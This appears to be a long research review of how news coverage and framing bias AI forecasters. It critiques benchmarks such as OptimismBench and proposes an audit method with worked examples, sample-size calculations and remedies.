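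Newer models can still be sensitive to a single article. *One Fabrication Is Enough* found that adding one genuine article moved 17% of forecasts on prediction-market questions across the 50% mark, compared with 7% in runs where the added article never reached the model. The paper doesn't report how many of these forecasts rose and how many fell.

More searching doesn't always help either. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from the exchange Kalshi, 27% of which resolved yes. Search improved every model's overall score but made seven of the ten less accurate on politics. Claude Opus 4.5 did best relative to the market when it made four to seven searches, and worse when it made 13 or more, though it may have searched more on harder questions. The paper doesn't report whether the extra searches led to higher forecasts.

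The best evidence of inflated forecasts in larger models is still Khandoga and colleagues' study of the Ukraine war. English-language material raised the models' forecasts of territorial capture by up to 2.4 percentage points, while only three of the 65 markets on territory resolved yes. The models could also use the market price, which probably limited how far their forecasts moved.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts rose more than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model with the same training data. Forecasts about diplomacy did not get comparably worse, so the way the articles described the fighting probably mattered more than the number of articles.

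## Negative news, framing and the tilt of a model's probabilities

News could also distort forecasts through its tone. It tends to be negative, so a forecaster that absorbed this tone would overestimate the probability of bad outcomes and underestimate that of good ones. *OptimismBench* labels 14 of its 16 models optimistic, which would be the opposite tilt, but its score can't distinguish optimism from a habit of rating every outcome too likely. The evidence that wording affects a model's judgment is stronger, though most of it concerns ratings of severity and risk, not forecasts.

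### Why news leans negative

Negative headlines get more clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the site's average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

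Editors therefore have a small incentive to choose negative wording, but they may not act on it. Upworthy's own headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Social media adds a stronger incentive. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) examined 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. Users shared links to the negative ones 1.91 times as much, after adjusting for other differences between the articles.

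Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, used language models to label the tone of 23 million headlines from 47 American outlets. Between 2000 and 2019, headlines became more negative in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The share expressing fear rose by 150% and the share expressing anger by 104%. The emotion labels are rough, since they matched a human's choice only 39% of the time, but two humans agreed only 36% of the time.

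But models learn from much more than news. News articles made up only 9% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. People also generally use more positive language than negative, a tendency that *Linguistic effects on news headline success* calls the Pollyanna hypothesis. So a model could absorb the overall tone of its training text without becoming pessimistic.

### Sixteen models and sixty scenarios

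One scenario in *OptimismBench* describes the owner of a neighbourhood clothing shop who is thinking of selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model estimates the probability that online sales become profitable in one prompt and the probability that they don't in another. The two answers should add up to 100%.

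The 60 scenarios cover exams, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. Cho and Koshiyama asked each question five to ten times and calculated a score they call Skew:

Skew = success − (100 − failure).

Models with a positive average are labelled optimistic, and those with a negative average pessimistic. GLM-4.7-flash scored highest, at +16.6, while GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro +4.2. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

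### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is success + failure − 100. It treats the two answers identically, so swapping them leaves the score unchanged.

The paper opens with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its score is −15, which makes it "pessimistic", although it gives success more than four times the probability of failure. A model that gave success 15% and failure 70% would get the same score. In a real example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. That pair scores −8, and the paper describes it as pessimistic.

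A positive score therefore shows that the two probabilities are too high in total, which is closer to yes-bias than to optimism. Unlike Spiro's study, *OptimismBench* includes each question in both forms, which helps to separate yes-bias from hedging. Hedging moves both answers towards 50%, and two answers of 50% add up to 100%, so hedging can't produce a positive score. If each of the 14 positive scores is divided equally between the two answers, the yes-bias is about 2 to 8 percentage points per answer.

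Some models lean the other way, as Opus and Sonnet do here. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models answering yes-or-no questions in English leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* reversed every question, and the forecasts were still much lower on average than the market's.

Measuring optimism requires separate success and failure answers, which the paper gives for six models. The last column below averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer. This removes yes-bias if the bias raised both answers equally.

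| | Success | Failure | Skew | Success, corrected for yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

Four of the six models gave failure a higher probability than success, but the paper calls three of those four optimistic. After the correction, the "pessimistic" Sonnet gives success a slightly higher probability than the "optimistic" Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. All six corrected probabilities lie between 46% and 52%, so these models differ little in optimism.

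We can't tell whether any of these figures is too high or too low, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama compare the averages with 50% and conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but 50% isn't the correct answer to these questions. One scenario is about someone two weeks into a new exercise routine, for whom a realistic forecast might be well below 50%. The results therefore show no sign of strong optimism and are at most weak evidence of pessimism.

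The score also exaggerates the differences between models. According to the paper, GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet would differ by 30 percentage points on whether someone keeps exercising. That figure is the difference between their Skew scores on health questions (+19.9 and −10.2), but each score combines two answers. If both answers contributed equally, the difference in a single forecast would be about 15 points.

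### Models before and after post-training

Base models are a fairer test of what models learn from training text, because any tilt in their answers should come from that text or the prompt. Post-training could hide or reverse it. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their chat versions.

| | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
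| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score of every Qwen model and raised that of every Llama model. The paper suggests, without testing it, that Qwen's developers put more weight on truthful answers and Llama's on helpful ones. Because of how Skew is calculated, these changes show that the sum of the two probabilities fell for Qwen models and rose for Llama models. They don't show that Qwen models became less hopeful or Llama models more so.

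The base models didn't all tilt the same way. Six scored above zero and five below, with an average of about −1.5. The three lowest scores came from the three smallest models, which may just be bad at the task. Some base models also often failed to answer usably, with the two larger Llamas giving a usable answer about 60% of the time and Mistral only 11%. The paper doesn't report the base models' success and failure answers separately, so even a large negative score isn't evidence of pessimism. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could calculate the missing figures.

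Two other studies tested base models and found signs of a positive lean. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judge whether research proposals are sound. The base model correctly identified 92.5% of the sound proposals but only 19.0% of the weak ones, and the chat model's results were almost identical. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. But these results could reflect a general bias towards answering yes rather than a bias towards rating research highly. A more aggressive prompt also reversed the error, with the base model correctly identifying 98.7% of the weak proposals but only 3.4% of the sound ones.

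In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, from −50 to +50. Eight of nine chat models clearly rated gains as stronger than equal losses. So did the base model Llama-3.1-405B, which on average rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have picked this up from the positive skew of human language, though they treat the base model's result as preliminary. These are ratings of feelings, so they don't show that the models assign gains a higher probability. The asymmetry mostly disappeared when two of the chat models rated many outcomes in the same prompt.

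### One added sentence

The wording of an article could move a model's forecast even if the model has no fixed tilt. Cho and Koshiyama tested something close to this by adding one favourable or unfavourable sentence to their scenarios. The favourable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

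This effect isn't purely framing, because the sentences contain facts. In a startup scenario, the favourable sentence says that several customers have stayed for multiple contract cycles, while the unfavourable one says that expenses have been rising almost as quickly as revenue. A sensible forecaster should change its estimate after reading either one, but the study doesn't show by how much.

The favourable sentences had the larger effect, the opposite of what one would expect if the models weighed bad news more heavily than good. But Cho and Koshiyama didn't check that the two kinds of sentence were equally strong evidence. Keeping customers for years may be stronger evidence in one direction than rising costs are in the other.

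### Loaded headlines with the same facts

In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tried to keep the facts fixed while varying the headline. They wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: an objective one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, a positive one, and a restatement in the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated the severity of each event from 1 to 5. The table shows how far ratings for the emotional and positive headlines differed from those for the objective headline, and how much of the bias disappeared when the models also read the article.

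| | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Reduction with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The effects had the same direction in all four models, and reading the article reduced them by more than half without removing them. If the reductions apply to the emotional headlines, about 0.2 to 0.35 points of bias remained. Systems that read whole articles should therefore be less vulnerable than those that see little more than headlines, such as the small models that Yuan and colleagues tested.

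Many systems instead read summaries written by another model, and it is unclear how summarising affects tone. An earlier study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT favours negative information when it retells a story, as people do. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable.

The models could spot loaded wording to some extent. When Zhou and Zhang asked how misleading each headline was, all four models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the objective ones. Yet the emotional headlines still raised the models' severity ratings, so a model that recognises slanted wording won't necessarily discount it.

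The emotional headlines moved ratings more than the positive ones did. This may be negativity bias, or the emotional headlines may just have used stronger language. They also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, so the information wasn't quite the same. Real headlines had a smaller effect. In 29 published pairs, the manipulative version raised severity by 0.19 to 0.54 points. Zhou and Zhang classified 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets and found strongly manipulative framing in a minority of them, from 6.8% at the state news agency Xinhua to 17.2% at the regional site Jingchu Net. The share was higher for health news, at 25.2%.

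The study did not ask the models for a forecast, which is its biggest gap for this report. A model could rate a flood as more severe after reading an emotional headline and still give the same probability that the flood will close a port. The study also gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

### The same probability in different words

Stating the same probability in two ways holds the facts fixed more strictly. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, financial, career and legal decisions. One version might say that an action has an 80% chance of success, and another that it has a 20% chance of not succeeding. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the person should go ahead, and the models answered yes, no or uncertain.

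The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, and the rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain". A yes became a no, or the reverse, in only 0.6% of cases. In a check on three of the models, the two wordings produced much more disagreement than repeated runs of the same wording, so chance can't explain the effect.

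The models also rated the action as riskier when the prompt mentioned failure, by 0.285 points on a five-point scale. The effect was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. One possible reason is that the negative version mentions an "80% chance of not succeeding" in the first case but only a 20% chance in the second.

*OptimismBench* isolates framing best of the three tests, but it measures advice. Its prompts state a probability that the models can simply repeat, and they did so accurately. An AI forecaster that reads the news usually has to infer the probability from descriptions of events, so the wording can influence the number more. Khandoga and colleagues' study of the war in Ukraine is closer to that situation, but its English-language material changed the facts available to the models as well as the framing.

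### Gloom about press freedom

The clearest case of pessimism concerns press freedom, a subject on which journalists report about themselves. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores 180 countries out of 100. The index relies mainly on a questionnaire for experts. Loaiza and colleagues gave the models the same 117 questions about every country and calculated scores in nearly the same way.

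All six models rated the press as less free than the experts did. On average, DeepSeek-Chat's scores were 5.6 points below the experts', Mistral Large's were 11.9 points below, and those of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2.5-32B and Falcon-180B were 16 to 17 points below. DeepSeek-Chat underrated 71% of countries, and GPT-4 underrated 97%.

The models underrated press freedom most in the freest countries. For every additional ten points a country scored on the press freedom index, the models' scores fell about 2.5 points further below the index. Loaiza and colleagues think this reflects what gets published. In a free country, journalists can report every threat to their freedom, while a repressive government can suppress such reports. A model that judges press freedom by the number of complaints would then rate free countries too low. A similar lack of bad news may have made ChatGPT too optimistic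 about Chinese companies.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody counted the reports about each country. Hedging could also explain part of the pattern, because a model that stays near the middle of the scale will underrate the freest countries most. But such a model should also overrate the least free countries, so hedging can't explain why the models scored most countries too low.

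The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. One question is what influence the government has over a media outlet's editorial board, which implies that it has some. A model that answers on that assumption will describe a less free press, whatever it has learned from the news. Loaiza and colleagues got similar results when they shuffled the order of the answer options for 22 countries, but shuffling wouldn't remove a bias caused by the wording.

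The pessimism also had exceptions. Five of the six models rated their developer's own country more favourably than their general pattern would predict, and DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points above the index. Post-training may have contributed to that score, or DeepSeek may have learned from more favourable Chinese coverage.

### Optimism about company news

Reading news doesn't always make a model's judgments pessimistic. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small chat model, 2.1 million Reuters alerts about American-listed companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. The model classified 67.6% of them as good.

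Some of that optimism was justified, because share prices rose by about 0.3% on average on those days. The paper doesn't report how many of the alerts came with a rise, so the size of any error is unknown. But there is indirect evidence that the model was too positive. When Chen and colleagues weakened an internal feature associated with positive sentiment, the model called only 58.4% of the alerts good, and a trading strategy based on its answers earned slightly better returns for its risk.

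Chen and colleagues attribute the optimism to post-training, though they didn't test the base model. The prompt may also have contributed, since it offered only two answers and listed the positive one first. Reversing the answers would have shown how much their order mattered.

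## How to test a forecaster for news bias

None of the studies so far compared forecasts for dramatic and undramatic events, with and without news, on enough questions to measure the direction of the errors. Khandoga and colleagues came closest, but their 65 territorial markets all concerned one war. Anyone could run the audit below on a forecaster if they can switch off its search and supply their own articles.

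### The steps

1. Write the questions, name the source that will settle each one, and set a forecast date. No article from after that date may reach the forecaster. Include dramatic events, such as attacks and bank failures, and slow ones, such as a gradual rise in rents or in deaths from diabetes. Ask each question in reverse as well, so that yes-bias cancels out.
2. Count the articles about each subject from the months before the forecast date. Leave later articles out of the count, because an event that happens makes news by happening. They would fill the heavily covered group with events that happened, and the forecasts for that group would look too low.
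3. Collect forecasts under three conditions: with no news, with the articles an ordinary search finds, and with balanced articles, in which the evidence for yes and for no is equally strong.
4. Repeat each forecast about five times in fresh sessions and take the average.
5. Rewrite some of the real articles in alarming language and again in reassuring language, without changing the facts, and ask for new forecasts.
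6. Once the outcomes are in, subtract them from the forecasts and average these signed errors by type of event and by amount of coverage.

A test should use forecasts made far enough ahead for a bias to show. In the Ukraine study, the three main models' average forecasts six hours ahead were within 0.3 percentage points of the market price, with or without the English material. A week ahead, they were 2.0 points too high without it and 3.4 points too high with it.

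Repeat runs show how much forecasts change when the input stays the same, which gives a fair baseline for changes that news seems to cause. When Lu and Zhang ran the plain Qwen twice on the same articles, about 12% of its forecasts crossed the 50% mark. Khandoga and colleagues instead used a coin toss as the baseline when they counted how often the English material wrongly moved a forecast towards capture. But only three of the 65 markets resolved yes, so most prices eventually fell, and even random upward changes would probably have been wrong more than half the time.

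The same problem affects the paper's control, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data already included the outcomes. Its upward changes were wrong 72% of the time, about as often as those of the other models. The paper treats this as evidence that the articles were at fault. Measuring how often upward changes between two runs of the same prompt were wrong would have shown how much the articles contributed.

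For the fifth step, an auditor could rewrite the articles a forecaster retrieves using the procedure in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026), although Liu didn't ask for forecasts. Liu had a model (GLM-5.2) rewrite 60 English news articles in three ways. It added favourable or unfavourable wording, changed which party was the grammatical subject or got prominent attribution, or moved facts up or down the page. Each type of change had three strengths (for wording, two, four or six edits), which made 540 versions. The model could not add or remove facts, alter names or numbers, or suggest new causes, and a validation step checked every version.

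### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an auditor asks 1,600 questions. Half are about dramatic events, 10% of which happen, and half are about slow ones, 30% of which happen.

| Average signed error | No news | Balanced articles | Real news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic events | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Slow events | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| All events | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

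With real news, the forecasts are 12 points too high for dramatic events and 10 points too low for slow ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the average error over all the questions looks excellent at only +1 point.

The errors made without news point to the training route, because the forecaster was given no articles that could have caused them. Their opposite signs help to rule out a bias towards answering yes, which would raise both averages. They also help to rule out hedging towards 50%, which would do the same because both kinds of event happen less than half the time. Attention bias in the training text fits better, although a model that had learned people's general fascination with danger would make the same errors.

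The best test of the retrieval route compares forecasts made with real news to forecasts made with balanced articles. Comparing real news with no news would mix the effect of the articles' content with the effect of having any articles. Balanced articles raised the average forecasts for dramatic and slow events by 0.02 each, a small rise like the one Lu and Zhang found. Replacing them with real news raised the average for dramatic events by another 0.06 and lowered the average for slow events by 0.08.

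Real news also contains useful facts, which should change forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster learns something useful, it raises some forecasts and lowers others, but its average forecast for the group still matches the share of events that happen. If the average moves further from that share, the forecaster has misread the news or the news was misleading.

The auditor then splits each type of event by coverage, with 400 questions in each group.

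| Average signed error with real news | Lightly covered | Heavily covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic events | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Slow events | −0.13 | −0.07 |

Errors are more positive for heavily covered events of both types, so drama alone can't explain the pattern. Heavily covered events may be more likely to happen, but signed error accounts for that by subtracting the outcome. For recurring events such as battles, the auditor could group them by articles per recorded event, as in Nemkova's attention ratio, as long as the groups have similar base rates.

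Finally, suppose that forecasts average 0.24 with the alarming versions of the articles and 0.19 with the reassuring ones. Framing would have caused the difference of five percentage points, because both versions report the same facts. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show which version led to more accurate ones.

### How many questions it takes

Errors on single questions are large, because a forecast of 0.2 is off by either 0.2 or 0.8. The number of independent questions needed in each group is

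*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) · *s* / *d*)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the errors and *d* is the average error the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size if it exists. With *s* = 0.35 and *d* = 0.05, the answer is about 385.

A standard deviation of 0.35 is realistic for forecast errors. A forecaster who answered 0.15 to all of Lu and Zhang's questions would have errors with a standard deviation of 0.36. For Spiro's models it was about 0.4, which raises the number of questions needed to detect a five-point average error to about 500. Karkar and Chopra had 25 questions per category, enough to reliably detect an average error only if it was about 20 points or more. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes twice as many questions in each group as detecting a five-point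 average error in one group.

Testing whether news changes a forecaster's predictions takes far fewer questions than testing whether those predictions are wrong on average. Each question has the same outcome with and without news, so the outcome cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. If articles change the forecasts by amounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 70 questions are enough to detect an average change of five points.

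The formula assumes the questions are independent, so asking the same question repeatedly doesn't increase the sample size. Khandoga and colleagues collected about 93,000 predictions but treated each market as a single observation, which left 65 observations for the territorial questions. They estimate that confirming the half-point effect of the English material on Gemini 2.5 Flash would take about 215 markets.

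Different versions of a question are also related. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes questions that ask for eight forecasts differing only in the date, from seven days to ten years ahead. If the errors on those eight forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, they count as about 1.5 independent forecasts under the formula given earlier for correlated states. The auditor would then need about 250 such questions, or 2,000 forecasts, to match 385 independent forecasts.

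Questions on different subjects can depend on the same event too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the result of the 2024 US election affected many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single event dominates the results.

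### Questions that come from the news

People tend to write forecasting questions about subjects that are already in the news, and researchers then narrow the selection. Karger and colleagues chose heavily traded prediction-market questions because these tend to be better written. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model writes the questions, up to three from each news article.

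A test whose questions are drawn from the news shares the bias it should detect. It may include a hundred questions about banks in trouble but none about a bank that no journalist mentioned. Greatly underestimating unreported dangers therefore won't lower a forecaster's score.

Writing questions from old news adds another problem, because the news mostly reports things that happened. In one dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. They estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy, so the wording seems to give away many of the answers.

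If a test includes too many events that happened, forecasts will look too low, which can hide an alarmist bias. The same thing happens when researchers score questions before their deadlines. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* calls this a form of survivorship bias.

Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various wars will start before 2036, each with a true probability of 20%. After a year, two wars have started, so two questions have resolved yes. The other 98 are still open because none can resolve no until 2036. An auditor who scored only the resolved questions would find an average signed error of −0.8 even for a perfect forecaster. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early. The solution is to use only questions that would have resolved by the time of scoring whether the answer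 was yes or no.

### Questions from data series

ForecastBench takes its market questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and uses software to generate its dataset questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of conflict. One template is for questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The original question bank had 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions.

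Dataset questions are better for detecting attention bias, because a series has a value for every month, whether or not journalists reported on it. An auditor could pick countries and months at random and then count the articles about each. The sample would include places journalists ignore in proportion to their number.

Dataset questions have drawbacks, though. About half of the question bank came from ACLED, which relies partly on news reports, so some unreported events are missing from the outcomes too. The templates also cover only whether a number will rise or fall, which excludes most one-off events, such as a coup or a merger. A forecaster that can look up the series may need no news at all. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that models have an advantage over people on dataset questions for this reason. A model could show no bias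 on these questions and still be badly biased on questions about coups. Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters' success carries over to less traditional questions.

The line between the two kinds isn't always clear. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's market questions include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which climate data can settle. Good Judgment has an interest here because it provides forecasts by human superforecasters, but the example is fair. For a test of news bias, however, how the question was chosen matters more than what settles it. Someone may have asked about July because heatwaves were in the news, whereas questions drawn at random from the climate record would mostly be duller.

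An auditor can use ForecastBench's questions but shouldn't use all of its scoring. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark compares forecasts with the crowd's forecast, which may share the same bias because the crowd also reads the news. The benchmark also enters 0.5 when a model doesn't answer a dataset question. If only 15% of the events happen, those entries are too high by 0.35 on average, which would make a model that often refuses to answer look alarmist.

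### Articles from after the cutoff

Search engines' date filters don't reliably keep out articles that reveal the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages about 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to each question's opening date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The language model gpt-oss-120b rated the pages, and its ratings exactly matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134.

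They describe four ways in which later information gets through:

- The publisher updates an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar links to newer stories. A 2016 article appeared beside a report of a North Korean missile test in December 2023.
- The page gives the wrong date. One page claimed that its last update was in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
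- The page leaves something out. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 that lists no war implies that there wasn't one by 2024.

Pages that reveal the answer can greatly improve accuracy. On 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without search, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that revealed the most. Every question had at least one page that revealed its answer, so the improvement on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

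Leaks are especially harmful in a test for news bias because they affect only the forecasts made with news. They pull those forecasts towards the outcomes, so news that made a forecaster more alarmist could appear to have corrected it. Leaks may also be more common for dramatic events, which get more follow-up coverage.

Replacing the search engine with a stored archive helps keep out information from after the cutoff. Lu and Zhang relied on crawl dates and found no cutoff violations among 10,000 retrieved articles. Filtering search results is less reliable. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 results that had passed its filter and found that 137 stated facts from after the cutoff. If such leaks occurred at random, nearly a fifth of forecasts that used 15 articles would include at least one.

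Alur and colleagues checked how much leaks could matter by rescoring their system as if it had answered 0.5 to every question that had several suspicious search results. Its Brier score hardly changed. This method doesn't suit signed errors, for the same reason that entering 0.5 for missing answers doesn't. An auditor should instead report the results with and without the suspicious questions.

The forecasts made without news can also leak the outcome if the model saw it in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for their models, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may know about later events. It is safer to use events after the model's release date, at least if the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, but waiting for the outcomes can take months.

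### Can models find the bias in an article?

The results of *BAIT*, published in October 2026, suggest that models can't yet reliably sort articles into slanted and neutral ones, which an auditor with thousands of articles might want them to do. Two trained annotators read 50 English news articles and marked passages likely to trigger one of nine biases in a reader. These biases include negativity bias, believing a claim because it is repeated, and accepting an expert's title in place of evidence. A third person settled disagreements.

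A test then measured how well GPT-5.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Grok 4.5 named and located the triggers in each article. The table shows their scores after they were given ten annotated examples. The first two rows are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| | Six models | One annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the triggers in an article | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.745 |
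| Locating them | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Articles with every trigger named and no extras | 5% to 13% | 36% |

The scores for naming triggers overstate the models' ability. Because 45 of the 50 articles contained a repeated claim, a model could be right about that trigger 90% of the time by always answering yes.

The models found negativity bias in 39 articles on average, compared with 23 in the final annotations. The models seem to have flagged negative words even where the facts justified them. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a plain report of a death toll. An auditor who removed every article a model flagged would therefore discard accurate reports of bad events and give the forecaster an unrealistically positive selection of news.

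The human annotations are also an unreliable standard. One annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in only 11. The models were given a one-line definition of each trigger, while the annotators had a detailed codebook and two rounds of practice. The articles covered only a few topics, including COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Nobody measured whether the marked passages changed a reader's beliefs or a model's forecasts.

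Recognising slant may not be enough to remove it. Liu asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 to identify the framing in the altered articles and then rewrite them neutrally. The models undid only 4% to 7% of the edits, and just 7% even when they had correctly identified the type and direction of the framing. The measure may be too strict, since a model that never saw the original article can't determine the order of its facts, and a rewrite could be fair without restoring that order.

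Neither test covers attention bias, which doesn't appear in any single article. The auditor can detect it only by comparing the number of reports with the number of events.

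## What corrects the bias and what does not

The most promising remedies for news bias correct a forecaster using real outcomes, which don't depend on how much coverage an event gets. Warnings, cautious prompts and neutral rewriting have helped less. The best systems of 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so they can't be making the very large errors seen in some small models, but they could still be off by several percentage points on dramatic events.

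### Base rates and warnings in the prompt

In 15 control scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama stated the probability, for example that "the acceptance rate is 25%". Every model repeated the figure, and the average Skew was zero. This shows only that models can copy a probability from the text. In a real forecast, the model has to find a base rate and decide which past events are comparable. For a troubled bank, it could use the failure rate of all banks or only of banks under investigation, and those rates may be very different.

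AI forecasters with search can do much of this work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that their speed lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates and detailed analysis. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. Such sources don't depend on news coverage. Data alone may still not be enough. Event counts made forecasts by Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o less alarmist about wars but didn't help the models pick the right months.

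Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, and they conclude that the warning removed about a third of its Skew of +10.0. But Skew adds two answers, so if both fell by 3.5 points, the Skew fell by about 7. A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its success answers and raise its failure answers, which might not change the Skew. Whoever writes a warning must also know the direction of the bias, and a forecaster that overestimates attacks and underestimates deaths from diabetes would need two opposite warnings.

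The cautious version of Qwen2.5-7B, with its base-rate prompt and stricter article filter, had a Brier score of 0.184 with news, compared with 0.250 for the plain version. The average forecast fell from 0.49 to 0.39, while 15% of the events happened. The excess therefore fell by less than a third, from 0.34 to 0.24, although Lu and Zhang write that the bias was halved. The cautious version may have removed more than half of the excess that came from the news, because the plain version already averaged 0.33 without any articles. Lu and Zhang changed the prompt and the filter together, so we can't tell which one helped.

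### One forecast per article

Lu and Zhang also had the plain Qwen make a separate forecast from each relevant article, plus one with no article, and took the median. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the improvement to removing the model's tendency to forecast higher probabilities after reading more articles, though they don't report the new average forecast. The score was still worse than the same model's 0.159 without news.

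The earlier example of a company sale shows when this method works. The base rate was 15%, and one report justified raising the forecast to 18%. If five outlets repeat the same story, each separate forecast is 18% and so is the median, which is correct. A forecaster that treated the reports as independent would reach 38%. If the reports really were independent, 38% would be correct and the median would be far too low. The median also can't correct a slant that most of the articles share.

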